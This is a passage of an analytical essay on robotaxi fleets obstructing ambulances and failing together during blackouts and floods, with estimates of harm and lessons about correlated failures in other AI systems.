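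A later study, *Delays in Emergency Care and Mortality during Major U.S. Marathons* (Jena, Mann and colleagues, 2017), measured the effect of blocked roads more directly. It compared older patients who went to hospital with a heart attack or cardiac arrest on race days and on other days. Ambulance journeys took 4.4 minutes longer on the morning of a race. Within 30 days, 28.2% of the race-day patients had died, against 24.9% of the others. The delay may not explain the whole difference. Robotaxi blockages also come without warning, unlike marathon closures, which cities plan months ahead.

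Delay matters in fires because they grow at an increasing rate. Engineers often assume that a fire's heat output rises with the square of time until the room is fully alight. On that assumption, the heat output after six minutes is 2.25 times what it was after four.

### When the balance would tip

A common defence of robotaxis is that they prevent far more harm in ordinary traffic than they cause by occasionally blocking an ambulance. Rough arithmetic shows under what conditions this would be false.

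Suppose that one in ten of the 55 serious crashes that Waymo's cars avoided would have been fatal, so that they saved between five and six lives over 271.3 million miles. Suppose also that each blockage delays an ambulance by two minutes, that one in 100 of these ambulances is on its way to a cardiac arrest, and that nobody has started CPR. Each blockage would then cause an average of about 0.0011 deaths, or one death per 900 blockages. About 5,000 blockages would offset the lives saved. That is one every 54,000 miles, or roughly one a year for each car, assuming it drives 1,000 miles a week.

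The San Francisco and Austin records described above contain fewer than 200 incidents in all, and many of those involved no ambulance. To reach the threshold, at least 24 blockages in 25 would have to go unrecorded. This is possible, since San Francisco received only one report for every 38 stoppages in the blackout, but it is unlikely, because a blocked ambulance is much more likely to produce a report than a taxi stalled on a side street. Counting strokes, severe bleeding and fires as well would lower the threshold, perhaps severalfold.

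Waymo estimates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 500 fewer if unreported human crashes are left out. Many of the avoided crashes would have needed an ambulance and blocked a lane while the crew worked.

On average, the defence is probably right about Waymo, but it assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile that a person would have driven. Robotaxis also drive empty between fares, and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, so Waymo prevents fewer crashes than its comparison implies. The safety record also covers only Waymo, so it doesn't show how a Tesla or a Zoox would compare.

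A more basic weakness of this argument is that robotaxis could obstruct less without losing any of their crash benefit. Obstruction would fall if companies answered the hotline promptly or if the cars cleared the lane before waiting for help. The good crash record supports keeping robotaxis on the road, but it is a poor reason to delay those fixes.

An average also doesn't show when the delays happen. For cardiac arrest alone, spreading delays out can be worse. Four-minute delays to ten patients without CPR would reduce their chances of survival by a combined 220 percentage points, while a single 40-minute delay can't reduce one patient's chance by more than it was to begin with. Clustered delays are dangerous because emergency services have few spare crews.

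Suppose a city has six spare ambulances. Dispatchers can send one of them whenever a robotaxi blocks another ambulance, so even if this happens on ten separate evenings, each patient may lose only a few minutes. But if robotaxis block ten ambulances at once, four patients have to wait until someone moves the cars. Fewer than six spares would be free in a blackout or an earthquake because demand rises, and that is also when cars with the same software are most likely to stop together. Companies should therefore report how many crews their cars delayed on the worst day of the year, along with the yearly rate.

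## What fleet-wide behaviour shows about learned systems in emergencies

Robotaxis do much of their harm to emergency services on the few days when many of them stop together. Four claims could explain this: shared software makes cars fail together; caution that suits one car can hurt a city when every car is cautious at once; backups tend to fail in the events they are meant for; and years of good average performance reveal little about the days when many cars stop. People also make these claims about other AI systems, so it matters how well the evidence from robotaxis supports them.

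### Cars that fail together

Suppose a fleet has N cars, and each has a probability p of failing on a given day. The average number of failures is Np, however the failures are related. The spread around that average depends on the pairwise correlation r, which is 0 if the cars fail independently and 1 if they always fail or work together. The variance of the number of failures is

Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

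Each car adds p(1 − p) to the variance, and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of cars adds r times as much. As a fleet grows, pairs far outnumber cars, so even a small correlation soon accounts for most of the variance.

With 1,000 cars and p = 0.001, an average of one car fails per day. If r is 0, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1, and ten or more cars would fail on the same day roughly once in 25,000 years. If r is 0.1, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is about 10. These figures could arise if no cars fail on 99 days out of 100, and on the remaining day each car has a 10% chance of failing, so about 100 stop. A company that published only its average number of failures would report the same figure for both fleets.

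When cars fail mostly together on a few bad days, the correlation between their failures, r, is roughly the share of the fleet that fails on such a day. In Wuhan about a tenth of the fleet stopped, and in the San Francisco blackout people had to retrieve at most 63 of 829 cars, or 8%. A correlation of 0.1 is therefore a reasonable guess, though it would be lower if many other cars failed on their own on ordinary days.

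The problem gets worse as a fleet grows. If failures are independent, a fleet that grows from 1,000 cars to 20,000 averages 20 failures a day, with a standard deviation of 4.5. If the correlation between failures, r, stays at 0.1, the standard deviation is about 200. A power cut in one city can't cause correlated failures across a national fleet, but a faulty update or a failed central server might.

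The best evidence that software itself causes shared failures is the queue of four or five Waymos that got stuck in the same way at one Austin junction. The larger stoppages in Wuhan and San Francisco are weaker evidence. The Wuhan cars probably lost the same link, and the San Francisco cars were waiting for the same staff, so cars with completely different software would have had the same trouble if they had depended on those services in the same way.

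The strongest reply is that shared software also lets one fix reach every car, whereas nobody can retrain or recall all of a city's human drivers at once. According to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026), all of the nearly 3,800 cars in the flood recall had an interim update by 20 April, the day a Waymo was swept into Salado Creek. Waymo owns the fleet, so it had no customers to notify. It can also take its cars off the road with a single decision, as it did across the Bay Area before the storms of late November.

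This is an advantage, but it mostly helps with the next emergency, and a mistaken fix also reaches every car quickly. The April update did not stop cars from getting stuck in Atlanta's floodwater a month later, even though the new restrictions were in place.

Human drivers fail together too. Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management chief, told the March 2026 hearing that the streets "just kind of went into gridlock" during the blackout, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Robotaxis were probably not the main cause of the jams, because the city has hundreds of thousands of human-driven cars and even a slight tendency among their drivers to make the same mistake can fill its junctions. But a person blocking an ambulance can usually respond to a shout, while a robotaxi may have to wait for an answer from the same overloaded office as hundreds of others. Nobody seems to have measured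 how strongly human drivers' mistakes are correlated in a blackout, so it isn't possible to say which group is worse.

### When every car is careful

Whether a car should ask for help at a dark signal depends on how long the answer will take and who is waiting behind it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent's answer prevents a crash once in 100,000 requests, and that a crash does as much harm as 10,000 hours of delay. Each request is then worth six minutes of delay. If the answer takes ten seconds and nobody is behind the car, it should ask. If the answer takes four minutes and five vehicles are waiting behind, the request causes 24 vehicle-minutes of delay, including the car's own, which is four times what the request is worth. It also lengthens the wait for every other robotaxi that needs an agent.

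A car can't tell from its own sensors how long it will wait for the company's help, because the junction looks the same whether the queue is short or long. The company would need to send it the current waiting time, so that it could ask less often or wait at the kerb when the queue was long. A fixed rule about when to ask will seem sensible when tested on one car at a time, because the problem appears only when all the cars apply it together.

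Chinmay Jain, who directs Waymo's work on driving behaviour, told the hearing that the scale of the blackout had combined with "our system's cautious approach" to junctions where all the traffic lights were out. Surfing Complexity's *Saturation* (2025), a post on a blog about failures in complex systems, points out that the confirmation checks Waymo had added to increase safety created a new way to fail.

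Tandon and colleagues list a smaller example from 2024, in which several robotaxis in Austin pulled over in severe weather, as their designers intended. Some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. Pulling over was a reasonable response for each car, but the cars needed better places to stop.

In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026), a computer scientist at the Verimag laboratory in France, expects systems of many agents to have undesirable collective behaviour even if each agent is safe on its own. His example is a robotaxi fleet that blocked a junction for hours, in which each car was "individually 'right' to follow its programmed logic". He blames the optimisation algorithm in each car for a jam that no single car could clear. If he means the San Francisco blackout, his explanation differs from Waymo's, which is that the cars were waiting for answers. His general point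 holds either way, but the example is weak evidence that optimisation caused the jam.

Too little caution across a fleet could be much worse than too much. If every car crossed dark junctions without checking and the software had a common flaw in judging cross traffic, the fleet could cause several serious crashes in an evening. Traffic recovers from a delay, although a patient may not, and nobody can undo a collision. This justifies keeping some caution in the cars, but not having them wait in the middle of a junction or keeping the same threshold for asking for help however long the queue of requests gets.

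### Backups under the same strain

A backup can have a high overall success rate even if it usually fails during blackouts, when it is needed. Suppose blackouts take up 0.5% of all hours, and the backup fails in 80% of those hours but only 0.6% of the rest. The company would still see an overall success rate of 99%.

Failures in an emergency usually aren't independent, which invalidates the common engineering practice of multiplying failure rates to show that two backups will rarely fail together. LightSource reports that transit experts thought Waymo was unprepared to lose traffic signals, electricity and mobile networks at the same time. The power cut also reached Waymo's depots and raised the number of emergency calls while dispatchers were waiting on hold to get robotaxis moved. Field crews also had to drive through the gridlock.

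Waymo's remote agents work far from San Francisco, so the power cut did not reach their offices, but they fell behind because the blackout increased demand for their help. Spreading staff across three time zones protects against losing an office, but a single event can still keep every agent busy.

The mayor's direct line to Waymo's executives also worked, presumably because few people have it. In its January filing, Waymo described further backup staff, including a team of incident managers on duty around the clock and more than 100 specialists it can call on during its most serious incidents. They may well be useful, but a specialist who can diagnose a fleet-wide fault is not necessarily free to answer a dispatcher or authorised to advise a car. Waymo does not say in the filing what these staff did on 20 December.

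The evidence supports this claim better than any of the others, though companies can reduce the problem by design. Each backup needs a separate check on what it depends on and who else will want to use it. Before the blackout, Smith and Wansley had already called for emergency plans that allowed for lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and retrieval crews, and a public that had come to depend on automated vehicles.

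### What the good years had shown

Three days after the blackout, Waymo cited its more than 100 million miles of driverless driving. Those miles are good evidence about ordinary crashes, but almost none of them were driven during a city-wide power cut. The fleet's experience of power cuts should be measured by the number of large outages it had been through, which was very small. If a large outage hits a city every ten years on average, a company has about a 61% chance of operating there for five years without experiencing one, however far its cars drive.

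Researchers call a related problem the "curse of rarity". *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) explains that safety-critical events are so uncommon that most available data carry little information about them. Recording more routine driving therefore does little to solve this problem.

Smaller outages had shown that Waymo's cars could recognise dark signals and that the confirmation checks were, in the company's words, "effective". They could not show whether the staff could keep up with several hundred cars at once. Surfing Complexity calls running out of capacity "saturation" and notes that the risk is easy to miss because it appears only under heavy load. An agent pool may answer within seconds at both 20% and 60% of its capacity, so prompt answers give little warning. A record of how many agents were busy would have been more informative.

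During the blackout, requests exceeded what the staff could handle only after a fairly calm afternoon, so even within one emergency, the first five hours were a poor guide to the sixth.

A smaller event six months before the blackout gave warning of the hotline failures. SFMTA reported failures from 8 June 2025 that were much like those on the night of the blackout. Inexperience with large outages is therefore a somewhat better excuse for the overloaded request queue than for the hotline.

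A fleet's average performance still matters in an emergency, because driving skill carries over from ordinary days. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday, and a company whose cars often crashed in normal traffic would be less likely to cope with an earthquake. But good driving does not show whether 70 people can look after the whole fleet. Philip Koopman told Reuters, in a report carried by Insurance Journal, that regulators would be "derelict" if they did not respond to a badly handled blackout by requiring some proof that companies can handle an earthquake. Companies could come much closer to that proof by simulating a surge of requests than by driving more miles, which would not count as proof.

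### How much is due to learning

Many of the failures had little to do with machine learning. The table sorts the main cases by cause: perception (what the car detects), decision (what it does in response, including rules that engineers wrote by hand), operations (staffing, charging and withdrawing cars) and infrastructure (power, networks and servers).

| Event | Most likely causes | Part played by learned software |
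|---|---|---|
| Ambulance blocked in Austin, March 2026 | Decision (the car yielded by stopping across the street), operations (a small geofence) | Unclear |
| Car swept into a San Antonio creek, April 2026 | Decision (it slowed for the water but did not stop) | Partial |
| Cars stuck in Atlanta floods, May 2026 | Perception, operations | Probably large |
| Failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, recalled November 2026 | Perception, decision | Probably large |
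| San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | Infrastructure, operations, decision (waiting at the junction) | Indirect |
| Wuhan stoppage, March 2026 | Infrastructure, decision (stopping in the lane) | Probably small |
| San Francisco, 4 July 2026 | Infrastructure, operations | Probably small |

These are judgements from public accounts, and some could change if the companies released more information. Perception failures are particularly hard to separate from decision failures, because a car that misses the cones in a construction zone looks the same from outside as one that detects them but gives them too little weight. When Waymo recalled its cars over freeway construction zones, the remedy addressed both perception and decision. It improved how well the cars recognised the zones and gave the zones a more appropriate priority over other freeway hazards, according to NHTSA (2026).

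If the cars in Wuhan stopped because they lost their link to the central system, as the professor quoted by Wang thought likely, replacing their learned parts with ones that never err would not have kept them from stopping. Any program instructed to stop when it lost its link would have stopped too, even one written entirely by hand.

The role of learning is less obvious in the blackout. A hand-written program could also have had a rule to check with a person when in doubt, but a perfect perception system would seldom be in doubt. Companies keep remote staff largely because learned systems make mistakes that are hard to predict, so learning helped create the demand for help that overwhelmed those staff.

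Tandon and colleagues have also sorted incidents by cause, but their categories are perception, planning and control. Of the 11 incidents in their table, five involve perception, six planning and seven control, with some counted more than once. The table has no category for staff shortages or network failures, so every incident is attributed to a part of the car. The North Beach jam of 2023, for example, is listed as a control problem, although slow remote advice contributed to it.

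*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) offers a loose comparison with autonomous vehicles. It describes 96 laboratory robots that completed 9,834 episodes of work and had 30 fault incidents. Nineteen incidents began with a computing or network fault, such as a computer running out of memory, nine with a hardware fault, and two because a robot was not ready. The computing and network faults affected the most robots, 18, but typically lasted only 15 minutes. The count covers faults that interrupted a robot, not tasks it attempted and got wrong, so it does not show that the learned software was reliable, but it suggests that ordinary engineering problems will remain common in fleets run by learned systems.

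### Three diagnoses

Koopman diagnosed an "operational management failure" because the company lacked the capacity to help so many cars at once, Fortune reports. He thought the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. On this view, the remedy is more staff, better plans and an earlier decision to stop.

In July 2026, NHTSA described the cars' inability to detect and respond properly to emergency scenes as a "functional insufficiency" in a letter (NHTSA, 2026). That places the fault in the product, so a recall can address it. Waymo instead described the blackout to the state regulator as a "novel challenge", which suggests that a careful company might also have been unprepared.

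The first two diagnoses overlap and are largely compatible, partly because they concern different events. NHTSA was writing about cars that drove into emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, while Koopman was talking about a power cut. After the blackout, William Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies autonomous vehicles, defended the technology by saying that "the vehicle is doing what it's supposed to do" and urged people to look at systemic issues (Hoodline, 2025). He was right that the wider system mattered, but NHTSA's term also covers cars that behave as designed, and these cars were designed on the assumption that somebody would always answer soon.

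Waymo's description is the weakest of the three. Smart Cities Dive quotes Koopman calling the failure "entirely foreseeable", although the combination of circumstances may have been new to the company. Others had also anticipated the failure in general terms. Smith notes that a since-disbanded advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation recommended scenario planning and "break-the-glass plans for emergencies" in late 2024, a year before the substation fire.

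Of the three diagnoses, Koopman's best explains the blackout, while NHTSA's better explains Austin and the floods. Neither fully explains Wuhan, because the link there appears to have failed first and a poor fallback rule then left cars in fast lanes.

### Lessons for other AI systems

Few researchers seem to have drawn detailed lessons for other AI systems from the robotaxi stoppages. Sifakis comes closest, using them to argue that reliable agents do not guarantee a reliable system. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI with physical bodies, proposes studying how local failures become collective ones, such as how a poisoned map, a compromised robot or a malicious update could cause unsafe behaviour across a fleet. It presents these as open problems, along with how to quarantine compromised machines.

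Work on language models goes further because researchers can run many models on the same questions and count the errors they share. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* cites evidence that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. Using several suppliers therefore provides less independence than it appears to.

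*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. Other researchers found many shared failures when they had AI agents write 48 versions of a program from Knight and Leveson's classic experiment with human programmers. The people in that experiment also worked separately and made overlapping mistakes, so the problem is not unique to machine learning.

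Making the models better may not help. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested language models as traders in simulated financial markets. Two highly capable models from different companies were more alike in their harmful errors than two weak models from the same company. If this holds outside the simulation, buying from several suppliers, the usual remedy, would not address the main cause of shared errors. The study did not test how the risk changes as the number of agents grows, which is the concern that the robotaxi fleets raise.

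*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assumes an even stronger link, treating financial agents that share a base model as having a failure correlation near 1. A bank would then have to add up the possible losses of all its agents, with no allowance for some working while others fail. This assumption is prudent for setting aside capital, but it would describe robotaxis poorly. With a correlation near 1, practically every car would stop or none would, but in both Wuhan and San Francisco most cars avoided the worst outcome. Cars with identical software still meet different streets and traffic, whereas the circumstances of financial agents that all receive the same market news at the same moment may differ less.

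*Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) is closest in subject because it covers AI used in emergencies. It lists possible harms, including synchronised failure through shared models or common dependencies, false alarms, and operators who trust the AI too much or too little under stress. The list helps planners decide what to test, but it doesn't establish how likely each harm is.

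Companies usually test an AI system by running one copy on many cases. The most practical lesson of the blackout is probably that they should also run many copies on one case, sharing the same limited staff and network, and measure how the delays grow. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* similarly recommends auditing correlations across a whole population of models as well as evaluating each one.

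### Where the comparison breaks down

A car can stop, which is often a bad response in a live lane but gives people time to walk over and deal with the problem. An AI agent that halts halfway through a series of trades or a change to a hospital's records may leave things in a state that keeps getting worse. Other systems, such as chatbots, are easier to stop than a taxi because they don't block a street when they go offline.

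The harm from a stopped car is also local. It can delay traffic and ambulances beyond the junction, but a jam in San Francisco does not close a road in Phoenix. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a few general-purpose models now support applications in healthcare, finance and education, so one fault could affect several sectors at once. These models are also harder to repair than Waymo's cars, because changing a model that many organisations rely on disrupts their work, whereas Waymo owns all its cars and can update them within days.

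The most important difference between the stalled Waymos and faulty language models may be how visible their failures are. Residents were filming the Waymos within hours, and the city could count them. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that when many language models make the same error, their agreement can make the answer seem reliable. A shared fault of that kind could go unnoticed for months, with no equivalent of a stuck driver to draw attention to it.

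The robotaxi cases offer hardly any evidence about the gravest worries about AI, that systems will pursue harmful goals or deceive the people in charge of them. The stalled cars were not working against anyone, and a police officer could drive one into a garage once the company released the controls.
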